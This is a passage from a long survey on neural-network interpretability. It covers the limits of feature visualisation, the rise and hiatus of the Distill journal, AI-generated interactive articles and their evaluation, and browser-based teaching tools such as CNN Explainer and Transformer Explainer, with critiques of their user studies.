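| its response changes no faster than a known limit | no | only if the limit is low |
| it is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | no | no |
| it is a straight line in one input | yes | yes |
| it is constant | yes | yes |

The theorem concerns what the pictures can guarantee, and it measures error on the worst possible image, which might be one that no camera would ever take. People can still learn from pictures of a trained network, and the experiments with photographs show that they learn something, at least about extreme cases. Units in real networks are apparently more regular than the theorem has to allow for, but nobody can tell from a picture how regular a particular unit is.

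The same logic applies to photographs if a tool shows only the few that activate a unit most, since these also reveal only where the function is high. A tool could instead show photographs from the whole range of activations, but catalogues generally show only the strongest.

### Replies to the criticism

The usual reply is that the pictures were never meant as proof. *Feature Visualization* warns that they "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" on their own. It uses them to form guesses and then checks those guesses against photographs, as with the fur channel in mixed4a. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using the pictures to explore rather than to confirm.

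*Probing the Probes* (2025) examines concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer that researchers fit to a concept such as "boat". Pictures optimised for vectors built by classification contained more background than pictures for vectors built by segmentation, which marks the pixels an object occupies. The boats came with more water, the cars with more road and the horses with more grass or hay. This suggests that the classification vectors partly encode the surroundings. The pictures alone would be weak evidence for this, but it is easy to test by showing the network a boat on dry land.

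Another reply is to show optimised pictures next to real examples. This is sensible, but the experiments don't show that it improves prediction. In the 2021 task, a mixture of five photographs and four optimised pictures did no better than either kind alone. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that finding real examples that clearly belong together doesn't prove that a feature influences the model's behaviour.

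The most ambitious reply is to change the networks. If a network had a simpler structure, we could learn more about it from its pictures, and the theorem's negative answer might become positive. Geirhos and colleagues suggest making networks more linear, and Zimmermann and colleagues argue for training networks specifically to be interpretable. Encouragingly, optimised pictures in the 2023 study were significantly more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, although photographs still worked better for both.

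Colin and colleagues favour features that fire in a small area. Across their six networks, the more concentrated a network's features were, the better people located and described them. They single out DINOv3, whose training encourages local features. People understood it better than DINOv2. Six networks are very few for such a correlation, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 may differ in other ways that matter. The 2023 study found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual units, though it used channels instead of autoencoder features and a different task. Training two otherwise identical networks, one with an added reward for local features, would be a much better test.

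### Which uses survive

Doubts about whether the pictures are faithful matter least when researchers use them for exploration. A researcher looking through hundreds of channels needs ideas about what to examine next, and a wrong idea does little harm if a test follows. For example, the baseball icon in the activation atlas only gave researchers a suspicion, and they got their evidence by pasting baseballs onto photographs of whales. That evidence would have been just as good if the idea had come from somewhere else.

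The icons in a semantic dictionary or a class graph also remain useful as names. As long as each channel keeps its own icon, a reader can notice when the same channel appears in two places. But a reader who takes an icon as a description of what the network detected in a particular photograph is relying on the kind of prediction that people made badly when activations were even slightly below the extreme.

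The pictures are not enough to confirm a claim about what a unit does. If an article states that a channel detects floppy ears, a picture of floppy ears adds little evidence, because the claim probably came from that picture. Photographs that activate the channel to different degrees are better evidence, as are artificial images in which only the ears change. To show that the network needs the channel to recognise a Labrador, a researcher has to alter the channel and see what happens to the output, because the attribution scores in these interfaces are only estimates.

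Feature visualisations are least suited to outside audits. People with access to a network can deliberately make its visualisations misleading, so a regulator who relied on a company's pictures would have to trust that the company had not done so.

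## Interactive articles as scientific publication, and why Distill stopped

Feature visualisation, activation atlases and the Circuits articles reached most readers through Distill, a journal whose founders wanted interactive web pages to count as scientific publications. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, launched it in March 2017 with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. It lasted a little over four years.

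### What a Distill article was

A Distill article was a web page with the formal features of a journal paper. Authors kept the text and the code for the diagrams on GitHub. Reviewers posted their comments there as "issues", the feature programmers use to report bugs. When an article came out, Distill made the article's repository public, so anyone could read the reviews.

According to Distill's instructions for authors, an editor took about one to four weeks to decide whether a submission suited the journal, and peer review took another one to three months. Reviewers assessed an article's scientific integrity, whether it advanced discussion in the field, and how well it communicated. Readers could raise objections after publication. If the author ignored a serious one, Distill could display it in the article's margin.

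*Feature Visualization* is a typical Distill article, with a permanent identifier, three anonymous reviews, a detailed list of who contributed what, and links to the code. Olah was an editor of the journal and co-wrote the article, so another researcher, Ian Goodfellow, handled the review.

Distill's founders and those close to them hoped to publish more than illustrated papers. Michael Nielsen's launch announcement, *Distill* (2017), describes an ideal article that lets "users" (he thought the word "readers" was no longer enough) change a machine learning model, test a hypothesis and see the result immediately. He called this form aspirational.

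### Research debt

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) compare learning a field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller by throwing stones on top. They call the climb a debt because much of the difficulty comes from ideas that nobody has gone back to tidy up and explain properly. Researchers tend to see the climb as a rite of passage.

They give a rough formula for what this costs. In a group of N people who all need to understand each other's work, each person's effort is about

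cost = a + bN

where a is the effort of explaining one's own work and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. Suppose a hasty explanation takes 20 hours to write and 5 to understand, while a careful one takes 60 hours to write and 1 to understand. In a group of ten, either kind costs each person 70 hours. In a group of a hundred, hasty explanations cost 520 hours each and careful ones 160.

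A careful explanation takes the author a lot of time, but the benefit goes to readers. Distill warned authors that an article often took more than 100 hours, and put its readership in the tens of thousands. With 30,000 readers, saving each one 12 seconds would make up for 100 hours of work, but the author wouldn't get any of that time back.

Olah and Carter think so few researchers do this work because explaining has no career path and colleagues don't regard it as a real contribution. They doubt that many researchers dislike explaining or want their work to look difficult. The field also can't leave explaining to less skilled writers, because a good explanation often changes the idea itself, which can take as much understanding as the original discovery.

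Distill was supposed to give researchers an incentive to publish interactive work. Carter and Olah (2017) argue in *Distill*'s launch post that without a venue, such work doesn't count as "real academic contributions". Authors who wanted credit also had to write a conventional paper, which Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* calls a "proxy paper". A journal with peer review, a serial number and entries in Google Scholar would give them a publication to list on a CV. The founders also offered $10,000 prizes and free software for building articles.

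### What a slider adds to a figure

Authors spent those hours on figures like the ones in the noise section of *Feature Visualization*. An image in Google's announcement of the article shows the layout, with sliders above a row of five pictures. The pictures are successive stages of one optimisation. When the reader moves a slider, for example to change how far the program rotates the image before each step, the whole row changes.

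One of these figures supports the claim that even a carefully tuned learning rate (the step size in gradient ascent) leaves noise in the picture. The claim covers all learning rates, but a printed figure could show only one or two, and a sceptic might suspect that they were badly chosen. A slider lets the sceptic search for a better one.

Sliders also help readers explore combinations of settings, such as random rotations together with some control of fine detail. A figure with three sliders and four settings on each has 64 combinations. Showing five stages of each would take 320 pictures, which is far too many to print, but a reader can get through the interesting ones in a minute or two. Readers can also compare methods more fairly by looking at each one at its best settings.

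Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 optimisation steps, so a page can't make new ones while someone drags a slider. The pictures have to be made in advance, which probably explains why the article's repository takes up 724 megabytes. Readers can test only the settings and units that the article includes. Anyone who wanted to try a different unit had to open one of the notebooks. The notebooks came closer to Nielsen's ideal for as long as they worked.

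### A journal run by its own authors

In June 2018, fifteen months after Distill launched, the publishing executive Kent Anderson attacked the journal in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), an article in The Scholarly Kitchen. He counted ten items in Distill, only one of them from that year. Of 26 authors, 21 worked at Google and 12 had been editors of the journal.

The last figure is less damning than it seems, because it counts author credits, not people. Olah had six credits, Carter had five, and Arvind Satyanarayan had one, for an article published before he became an editor. Still, one editor, Olah, helped write six of the ten items.

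Anderson also disputed the founders' description of Distill as an independent organisation. He could find no legal entity behind it, Google owned its web domain, and the editors didn't answer his emails. When a commenter pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had published journals, he replied that those journals carried their companies' names and that Google should be equally open. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, answered on downes.ca that The Scholarly Kitchen largely represents publishing companies, and that researchers already took Distill seriously without the extra management Anderson recommended.

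Distill barred editors from handling their own articles. This addressed the conflict of interest in individual decisions, but it didn't widen the pool of authors.

### The 2021 statement

When Distill's editors announced its hiatus in July 2021, they said they had given some early articles more than 50 hours of help with diagrams, writing and structure. They compared this to the work of writing a short article of their own, and they were volunteers with other jobs. Their help often came too late to change an article's foundations.

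Coaching authors also put Distill's editors in an awkward position, because after weeks of helping an author they had to accept or reject the result. Some editors had contributed enough to deserve co-authorship, and authors offered it, but accepting it meant yet another article with an editor's name on it. To avoid looking corrupt, Distill held back several articles by its editors that the team thought readers would have valued. Several volunteers burned out, reviewing slowed down, and the team began to worry that a half-hearted Distill was discouraging other people from starting something better.

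In the statement, the editors also rejected the idea behind the journal, that the lack of a venue was the main thing holding people back. In their experience, open-minded institutions valued a good interactive article wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. They concluded that the main obstacle was the effort each article took and the rare mix of scientific and design skills it required.

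This is the judgement of a few insiders, who offer no figures on hiring or submissions. Effort and credit are also hard to separate. *Research Debt* had already said that good explanations take enormous work, and the founders expected credit to make that work worthwhile. If Distill articles had reliably led to jobs, more people might have spent the 100 hours. The journal's own standards also added to the effort, since Distill turned away articles that other journals might have published. The statement is most convincing on the narrower point that founding a journal did not produce enough credit to make the work worthwhile.

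### What came after

The editors recommended that authors publish interactive articles themselves, and they left the Distill template free for anyone to use. They held up as a model the researcher David Ha, who worked with collaborators to give articles, such as one on "world models", their own websites. A separate site also gives authors from different institutions a neutral place to publish, which had been one of the journal's selling points. The editors suggested asking colleagues for feedback before publication, which they had found faster and often more useful than formal review. This works better for authors who already have well-informed colleagues.

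Templates have become easier to use since then. *Bringing paper to life* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, describes one that its makers place "in the direct continuity of Distill". Authors write in Markdown, a simple text format, and the software produces a web page with equations, references and a PDF copy. Hugging Face has used it for several purposes, including a long guide to training language models. The template handles the page around a diagram, but someone still has to design and code the diagram itself, which took up many of the hours spent on Distill.

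The 2021 statement also pointed authors to VISxAI, a workshop that began in 2018 and is part of IEEE VIS, the main academic conference on visualisation. VISxAI asks for "explainables", or interactive articles about how AI techniques work. An early example is a visual introduction to Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. The workshop has outlasted the journal, and the IEEE VIS programme for November 2026 in Boston lists its ninth edition, with organisers from Google DeepMind, Apple, IBM, MIT, Harvard and ETH Zürich.

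The closest successor to Distill's interpretability articles is Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a company website that has published research on language models since December 2021. It lists the Distill Circuits articles as its starting point, and its pages look much like the journal's. Several people who worked on Distill's articles moved to this kind of work. Everything on the site carries Anthropic's name, which meets Anderson's demand for openness, but the company also decides what appears there.

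The thread publishes both long papers and short, less polished notes. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Distill had tried something similar with its own threads, such as Circuits, which collected short articles and commentary.

The thread still produces interactive tools. In May 2026, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduced a viewer for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. A month later, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that the public site Neuronpedia had made the viewer available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Upkeep may be a problem again, as it was for Lucid. Anthropic's *headvis* repository is marked as unmaintained, so the viewer's future depends on sites such as Neuronpedia.

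### When a language model writes the page

If effort was the bottleneck, language models that write web code should matter more than any journal. Tang, Lan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ViviDoc* that making an interactive article by hand takes days or weeks. Their system produces one from a topic such as "What is Bernoulli's equation?"

It begins with a plan. For each diagram, a language model writes down four things, which a person can edit before there is any code. In a lesson on π they might be:

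- **State:** a circle's radius, on a slider from 0.5 to 5, and the circumference and diameter that follow from it
- **Render:** a circle of that size, with the numbers beside it
- **Transition:** dragging the slider changes the radius and updates everything else
- **Constraint:** circumference divided by diameter stays at about 3.14159

The constraint is what the reader should discover. A second step turns the plan into text and code. With Gemini 3 Flash, the system wrote about 505 characters per second, so a 50,000-character page would take less than two minutes.

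With the plan, 92% of the buttons, sliders and menus responded when a test program operated them, compared with 85% without it. With two other models, only 65% and 73% responded, even with a plan. Few of the controls made by two general-purpose agent systems worked at all. But a control counted as responding if anything on the page changed, so a slider that displayed the wrong value of π would pass.

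Twelve people also rated pages on nine topics without knowing which system had made them. ViviDoc averaged 4.33 out of 5 for interaction design, and the next best system averaged 3.55. Tang and colleagues took the topics from 101 existing interactive documents, including some from Distill, but the raters compared only AI-made pages, so the scores don't show how close ViviDoc comes to a page that a person spent 100 hours on.

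Other systems start from a finished paper. *PaperVoyager* (2026) describes an agent that reads a PDF, lists the mechanisms worth exploring and builds an interactive module for each. Recreating something like the noise figure in *Feature Visualization* would be a reasonable test. A language model could probably write the sliders in a minute, but it would also have to run the optimisations to produce real pictures and choose settings that make the comparison fair. This takes scientific judgment, and it is the part of the work that *Research Debt* predicted would be as hard as discovery.

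Errors in an interactive page can also be hard to notice, because an animation of a mistaken formula looks just like an animation of a correct one. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk for mathematics by connecting the page to a proof that a computer can check. One of its examples is the theorem that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x above 2. When the reader sets x to 2, the system runs the formal proof on that value, gets 3, which is prime, and marks the steps that fail. The numbers come from the proof rather than a language model, but a language model still matches the written steps to the formal ones and can make mistakes. In a study with 16 people, those who used the interactive proofs answered questions about the proofs more accurately than those who had a chatbot.

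### Scoring interactivity with a finite-state machine

Now that anyone can generate hundreds of explorable explanations, people need a way to sort them. In June 2026, Wang, Wang and Wen proposed one called EE-Eval in *Evaluating Interactivity*. It describes each page as a finite-state machine, which lists the states the page can be in and the events that move it from one to another.

A page that animates a sorting algorithm might have the states "ready", "running", "paused" and "finished". Pressing "play" moves it from "ready" to "running", and reaching the end of the list moves it to "finished" without a click. Wang and colleagues write the machine as a graph

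G = (V, E, M)

where V is the set of states, E the set of transitions between them, and M a description of what the page should teach. A language model reads the page's code and extracts the machine. The program then compares it with an "ideal" machine for the same concept. Experts made a few of these ideals by hand, and a language model produced the rest for people to check.

The comparison has three parts. The structural part mainly compares sizes. For the number of states it uses

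S_node = 1 − | |V₁| − |V₂| | / max(|V₁|, |V₂|, 1)

and it does the same for transitions. The semantic part turns the names of states, actions and events into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, so "idle" and "waiting" count as close. The last part, S_iso, is 1 if the two machines have matching patterns of connections and kinds of state, and 0 otherwise. The total is

S = 0.4 · S_struct + 0.4 · S_sem + 0.2 · S_iso

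Suppose the ideal has 5 states and 8 transitions, and a generated page has 4 states and 6 transitions. The page's two size scores are 0.8 and 0.75. If the structural part is their average, 0.775, the semantic part is 0.9, and the patterns don't match, the total is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.67. Without a match, no page can score above 0.8. A page loses points for having more states or transitions than the ideal, as well as for having fewer.

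Wang and colleagues applied this to 2,497 pages about 127 computer science concepts, made by six language models. Six people with training in computer science rated 166 of the pages, two raters per page. The table shows how well three automatic scores correlated with their ratings. A model produces the screenshot score from pictures of the page, and the unit tests operate the page's controls automatically. The "ordinary" pages reflect the mix that the models produced. The researchers chose the "misleading" pages for their strong surface features, such as attractive graphics with little meaningful interaction.

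| Score | Interactivity, ordinary pages | Visual quality, ordinary pages | Interactivity, misleading pages | Visual quality, misleading pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | 0.728 | 0.690 | 0.210 | −0.148 |
| Screenshots | 0.530 | 0.628 | −0.019 | 0.674 |
| Unit tests | −0.600 | −0.630 | −0.090 | −0.298 |

The state machine did best on ordinary pages. The unit tests were misleading, because pages that people liked tended to fail more of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to brittle test scripts that break on complicated pages.

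The 0.728 is probably inflated, though. The state machine contains no information about how a page looks, yet its score correlated at 0.690 with visual quality. A likely reason is that the six models differ greatly. Two are tiny, with about half a billion and one billion parameters, and a model that writes bad code tends to produce pages that are bad in every respect. Any score that separates strong models from weak ones would then correlate with all the ratings. Wang and colleagues also chose the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 because those values agreed best with a subset of human ratings.

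On the misleading pages, the correlation with interactivity fell to 0.210, which is not statistically significant. People need such a score most for these pages, because modern language models rarely produce pages that look broken. The best model in the test, GPT-5 Mini, was far behind the leading models by late 2026.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than the newer GPT-4o-mini, which does better on coding tests. This result could count for or against the method. Wang and colleagues suggest that the older model lays out its interactions more explicitly, but its code may just be easier for the extracting model to read. Comparing people's ratings of the two models' pages would help settle this.

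Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a list of separate states describes continuous interaction poorly. The sliders in *Feature Visualization* might reduce to a single transition, "reader moves slider, pictures change", and a figure with well-chosen settings would then have the same state machine as one with useless settings. EE-Eval also doesn't check whether the content is correct, so a page that sorts a list into the wrong order could get full marks.

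## Teaching tools that run a network in the browser, and what learners gain

A catalogue such as Microscope shows how units responded to images someone else chose. Some teaching tools instead give learners a working network, so they can upload a photograph or change a setting and see the activations change. The figures in Distill's articles seldom allowed this, because most of the pictures had to be computed in advance.

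Teaching tools usually run networks much smaller than InceptionV1. They explain how the network calculates a channel's activations from the layer below, but mostly not what the channel detects, which is what a catalogue helps people find out. To use a catalogue, people need to know already what a channel is.

### TensorFlow Playground

TensorFlow Playground, which the Google Brain team released in 2016, trains a small network on dots in a plane. Shan Carter, who later co-founded Distill, helped make it. In the basic exercise, each dot belongs to one of two classes, and the network learns to predict the class from the dot's two coordinates. The learner picks the number of layers and neurons, sets the learning rate and starts the training. As the weights change, the learner can watch the error fall and the boundary between the two predicted classes move.

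A network with no hidden layer decides by the sign of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates. The points where this equals zero lie on a straight line, so no amount of training can separate a cluster of blue dots from a ring of orange dots around it. With a hidden layer of three or more neurons, the boundary can bend until it closes around the cluster. A learner can discover this in a minute or two by adding neurons.

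Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) object in *CNN Explainer* that the Playground doesn't explain the underlying mathematics. They also think learners may struggle to apply what they learn from dots to realistic data such as photographs.

### CNN Explainer: from the whole network to one pixel

Before building CNN Explainer, its designers interviewed four instructors and surveyed 19 people who had already studied convolutional networks. Many of those surveyed had found the layers' calculations hardest, and most wanted a tool that would show the network's overall structure. The instructors thought students had trouble connecting the calculations to that structure.

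The tool runs a network called Tiny VGG in the browser. It sorts colour images of 64 by 64 pixels into ten classes, including pizza, koala, espresso and school bus, and gets 70.8% of test images right. It has four convolutional layers, each followed by a step that sets negative values to zero, and a pooling layer after every second convolution. Its 3×3 filters can't be centred on the outermost pixels, so each convolution trims the grid by one pixel on every side. The first two convolutions reduce the width from 64 to 62 to 60, and pooling halves it to 30. Two more convolutions reduce it to 26, and pooling halves it to 13.

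CNN Explainer opens with a view of the whole network, showing each channel (which it calls a "neuron") as a small red and blue heatmap. Pointing at a channel shows which channels in the layer below feed into it. When the learner clicks it, the distant layers fade and an animation shows a filter sliding across each input channel to produce one intermediate map per input. The program adds these maps and a constant to get the channel's activations.

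A further click opens the arithmetic for a single position. Suppose the filter is over a place in the red channel where a dark area meets a bright one:

```
pixels              filter            products
0.2  0.2  0.9       -1   0   1        -0.2   0   0.9
0.2  0.3  0.9       -1   0   1        -0.2   0   0.9
0.1  0.2  0.8       -1   0   1        -0.1   0   0.8
```

The nine products add up to 2.1. On an evenly bright patch they would cancel out, so this filter responds to edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. The green and blue channels have their own filters. If those give −0.4 and 0.3, and the constant is −0.5, the output at this position is 2.1 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.5. The next layer keeps the 1.5 because it is positive.

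That one output took 27 multiplications, and the first layer repeats them at 62 × 62 = 3,844 positions for each of its channels. When the learner moves the pointer over either map, the tool shows the real pixel values and weights for that position.

A separate diagram lets the learner change the size of the filter and its stride, which is how many pixels it moves at a time. Without padding, the output's width is

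(input width − filter width) / stride + 1

With an input 5 pixels wide, a filter 2 pixels wide and a stride of 2, the output would be 2.5 pixels wide, so the filter doesn't fit evenly. One student in the team's study suspected from the text that some combinations would fail, then found one by trying.

### From logits to probabilities

The last pooling layer of Tiny VGG produces ten channels of 13 by 13, or 1,690 numbers. The network lines these up in a single row, and each class's logit is a weighted sum of all of them plus a constant. Tiny VGG can therefore give a detector more weight at the top of the picture than at the bottom, unlike InceptionV1, which averages each channel over its positions first.

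CNN Explainer shows the ten logits as circles, with darker orange for higher values, next to the softmax formula. Pointing at a circle highlights the matching number in the formula, and vice versa. The learner can see that the probability of each class depends on all ten logits.

One student uploaded a photograph of a pizza topped with bell pepper to CNN Explainer. The network gave its two most likely classes probabilities of 0.71 and 0.20, so their logits differed by ln(0.71/0.20), or about 1.27. The student noticed a high score for "ladybug" and guessed that a red dot was responsible. CNN Explainer shows every step of the calculation but, unlike attribution methods, doesn't estimate how much a particular part of the image contributed. The student could still have tested the guess by painting over the dot and uploading the picture again.

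### Watching a network train

Tiny VGG is already trained when the learner first sees it. Wang and colleagues left training out because the browser would have to download many images and the network would learn slowly. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) describes a tool that shows training step by step, though for networks that take rows of numbers instead of images. With one of its datasets, the network learns to predict the species of an iris flower from four measurements.

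In each round of training, green pulses travel forward through the network with the activations. Red pulses then travel back with the gradients, and the weights at each neuron change when the red pulse arrives. The learner can therefore compare the weights before and after. The standard rule for the change is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the network's error and η is the learning rate. If a weight is 0.45, its gradient is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 0.43. NeuroViz also writes out each neuron's equation with its current weights, which TensorFlow Playground doesn't do.

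The timing of the animation could mislead a careful viewer. Training software normally computes all the gradients from the old weights and then updates all the weights together. The animation changes the later layers first, so a viewer might conclude that the earlier layers' gradients depend on the later layers' new weights.

### Watching a prediction form in a vision transformer

*ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to a vision transformer with 24 layers. The learner uploads an image and watches the program cut it into patches and turn each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers. The network adds one more list, the class token, to gather information from the patches, and finally uses it to classify the image.

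In each layer, attention determines how much information each patch takes from the others. The network computes a "query" for the patch and a "key" for every patch, multiplies the query by each key number by number, and adds up the products. It then divides each total by a constant and applies softmax. This network has 16 attention heads in each layer, working in parallel on 64 numbers each, so the constant is √64 = 8. If the totals for a dog's ear are 16 with the snout and 8 with the grass, dividing by 8 gives 2 and 1. After softmax, the ear takes e (about 2.7) times as much information from the snout as from the grass. ViT-Explainer animates these steps and then draws the result over the image.

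Its other main view uses a logit lens, a technique that reads a prediction from a layer before the network has finished. Normally the network computes class scores only from the class token that leaves the last layer. ViT-Explainer uses the same calculation after every layer:

z(k, l) = w(k) · h(l) + b(k)

Here h(l) is the class token after layer l, and w(k) and b(k) are the final weights and constant for class k. The tool plots the top classes' scores as curves across the layers. A learner might see "beagle" score highest at layer 12 and "Labrador retriever" overtake it by layer 20.

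The early parts of such curves need careful interpretation because training fitted the final weights only to the last layer. A middle layer may already contain information about the dog in a form these weights can't use. The curves also don't show which patches or units made a score rise.

### Live computation, free input and model size

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *PatchLens* that tools for teaching people about language models have had to limit either the size of the model or what learners can try. A browser can run a small model on whatever the learner types. Designers who want a large model usually record its calculations in advance, so the learner can't try anything new.

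*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) downloads GPT-2, a small, early language model, and runs it on any text. It also includes five precomputed examples for people with slow connections. GPT-2's smallest version has about 124 million weights, which take up half a gigabyte at four bytes each. A model with 70 billion weights would need 140 gigabytes even at two bytes each, far more than a web page can load.

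PatchLens avoids the compromise by sending the learner's text to a shared research server. Its main view is a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell uses a logit lens to show the token closest to the model's internal state at that point.

The learner can also drag a cell from one grid to another, which copies that state into a second run of the model. In one example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". After the learner copies in one state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris". A logit lens alone can't show that copying a state can change the answer.

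| Tool | Model | Where it runs | What the learner can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Playground | a few layers of neurons | browser | settings, with ready-made data |
| CNN Explainer | Tiny VGG, ten classes | browser | any image |
| Transformer Explainer | GPT-2 | browser | any text |
| LLM Visualization | a very small GPT | browser | nothing, because the text is fixed |
| AnimatedLLM | several larger open models | nowhere, since it replays recordings | nothing |
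| ViT-Explainer | 24-layer vision transformer | server | any image |
| PatchLens | up to 405 billion weights | server | any text |

Download size is less of an obstacle for image networks. InceptionV1 has only 6.8 million weights, or about 27 megabytes at four bytes each, so a browser could easily load it. Fitting a network on the screen is harder. CNN Explainer can draw every channel of Tiny VGG, but nobody could take in all 528 channels of InceptionV1's mixed4d layer at once.

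Hernandez and colleagues had the same problem, even though their model runs on a server. Transformers of this kind often divide an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. Adding the class token gives 197 items, so the attention table has 197 × 197 = 38,809 numbers. Hernandez and colleagues use a 3 by 3 grid instead, which reduces the table to 100 numbers, few enough for a learner to read in full. With such large patches, the network may recognise a dog but get the breed wrong, and its attention patterns may differ from those of a network with smaller patches.

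Transformer Explainer and CNN Explainer do their calculations on the learner's own computer. They need no server for the calculations, so keeping them online costs little however many people use them. Transformer Explainer has had more than 490,000 users.

### Enjoyment and ease of use

Most studies of these tools have asked users whether they liked them. Wang and colleagues watched 16 students use CNN Explainer in video calls of about 50 minutes. All the students wanted to learn about convolutional networks, and on average they rated their knowledge of them at 2.06 out of 5. After a short introduction, they thought aloud as they explored the tool with a list of features to try.

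The students' average ratings were above 6 out of 7 on every question except whether the tool was easy to understand. The animations were the most popular feature. But students who watched the filter slide across the image said they understood convolution only after using something else, such as the written notes or the view with the formula. Similarly, in Brusilovsky's experiment, many beginning programmers needed an explanation in words after an animation had failed to help. Some of the students using the tool also wanted to know why the network had certain layers. One could calculate the result of max pooling but couldn't see its purpose.

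Several other teams used the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where 68 is about average.

| Tool | People | Score | Who did the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Explainer | 6 | 90.42 | its developers |
| NeuroViz | 31 | 80.97 | its developers |
| TensorFlow Playground | 31 | 77.82 | NeuroViz's developers |
| Transformer Explainer | 31 | 66.85 | NeuroViz's developers |
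| CNN Explainer | 31 | 65.48 | NeuroViz's developers |
| PatchLens | 32 | 59.1 | its developers |

Scores from different studies aren't comparable. Five of the six people who tried ViT-Explainer had already taken courses on the subject or worked in the field, while PatchLens's users had no formal background in AI. Although the ViT-Explainer group was enthusiastic, some of them couldn't tell which parts of the page they could click.

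The four scores from the NeuroViz study are easier to compare. Sharma and Rawassizadeh asked graduate students who had already studied neural networks to try seven tools for five to seven minutes each. NeuroViz and TensorFlow Playground did not differ significantly. Sharma and Rawassizadeh also treat NeuroViz's lead over CNN Explainer as just short of significant, but that is because they corrected for multiple comparisons twice, multiplying each p-value by six and dividing the threshold by six. With a single correction, the lead is significant. The study still provides little evidence about beginners, and a few minutes may be too short for a tool with several levels of detail.

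Interactive features can also get in the way. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, made mock-ups of explanations for a program that identifies birds. The explanations were heatmaps, lists of concepts or matching image regions. Each kind came in a static version and three interactive ones:

- a slider that hides less important parts of the explanation
- labels or markers that appear when the user points at something
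- menus that change the bird, such as the colour of its wing, and update the explanation

The 24 participants tried all twelve combinations. They preferred the labels and markers to both the static version and the menus. Half of them found the menus overwhelming. The six menus had two options each, giving 64 possible birds, and people had only about two minutes. In 61 of 72 trials, they dealt with this by changing one thing at a time and changing it back before trying the next.

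The menus were also the most useful for investigating the program. Twenty people said the menus helped them see the program's logic, and six used them to correct a misunderstanding of the static explanation. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time. This limit would also suit Distill-style figures with several sliders.

### Test scores

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, with 605 adults in the United States. The experiment used four of Google's explorable explanations about AI, which cover how datasets reflect their makers' assumptions, how to measure diversity, how to measure fairness, and what language models have learned. None of them shows the inside of an image network. In the one on language models, the reader hides a word in a sentence and sees how the model's guesses change when the surrounding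 words change.

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to the interactive version, a PDF with the same explanations, or no tutorial. Each combination of topic and format had about 50 people. Before and after, everyone answered multiple-choice questions about realistic cases, such as a program that screens job applications. They had to identify the problem and choose ways to reduce it.

People who used the interactive versions improved on three of the four topics. On datasets, their average score rose from 0.53 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect. But the average for people with no tutorial also rose, from 0.46 to 0.58, a gain only 0.02 smaller. On diversity, the gains were 0.12 with the interactive version and 0.08 with no tutorial. Answering the first set of questions may have helped, or the second set may have been easier.

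The PDF sometimes did very well, as on datasets, where its readers' scores for identifying the problem rose from 0.37 to 0.70, while scores for the interactive version rose from 0.46 to 0.65. The interactive version did better at getting people to choose solutions on diversity and fairness.

To compare the formats overall, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the final scores for what people knew at the start. PDF readers scored 0.01 lower than users of the interactive versions, with a standard error of 0.03, and people with no tutorial scored 0.04 lower. Neither difference was significant. The first result makes it unlikely that interaction raises scores by more than about 0.07 on average compared with the PDF. Zhao and colleagues still conclude that interactive simulations are effective, based mainly on the improvement within each group. That improvement doesn't separate the effect of the tutorial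 from the effect of taking the test twice.

Scores on language models fell in all three conditions, perhaps simply because the second set of questions on this topic was harder. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that these models are harder to understand because they work with probabilities, but that can't explain why people who read nothing also did worse.

All participants also answered questions about the topics they hadn't been assigned. After adjusting for scores on the assigned topic, people with no tutorial scored 0.14 lower on these questions than users of the interactive versions, a significant difference, while PDF readers scored 0.06 lower, which was not significant. A tutorial therefore seems to have helped people reason about AI more broadly, but the case for making it interactive is weak.

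Cho and colleagues got a more favourable result in a study of 90 people published in 2026. People who used Transformer Explainer answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who used a blog post or a video. This is good evidence for the tool as a whole but weaker evidence for interaction, because a blog post and a video can also differ from the tool in their diagrams, wording and order. Zhao and colleagues' PDF kept the same explanations without the interactive parts, and the advantage nearly disappeared.

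Lincroft and colleagues then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer. They randomly assigned people without a background in AI to one of the tools, and 61 remained in the analysis. On a test of 13 questions with four options each, where guessing would average 3.25 correct answers, PatchLens users averaged 7.44 and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. The study therefore doesn't show whether the tools taught equally well, but a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely.

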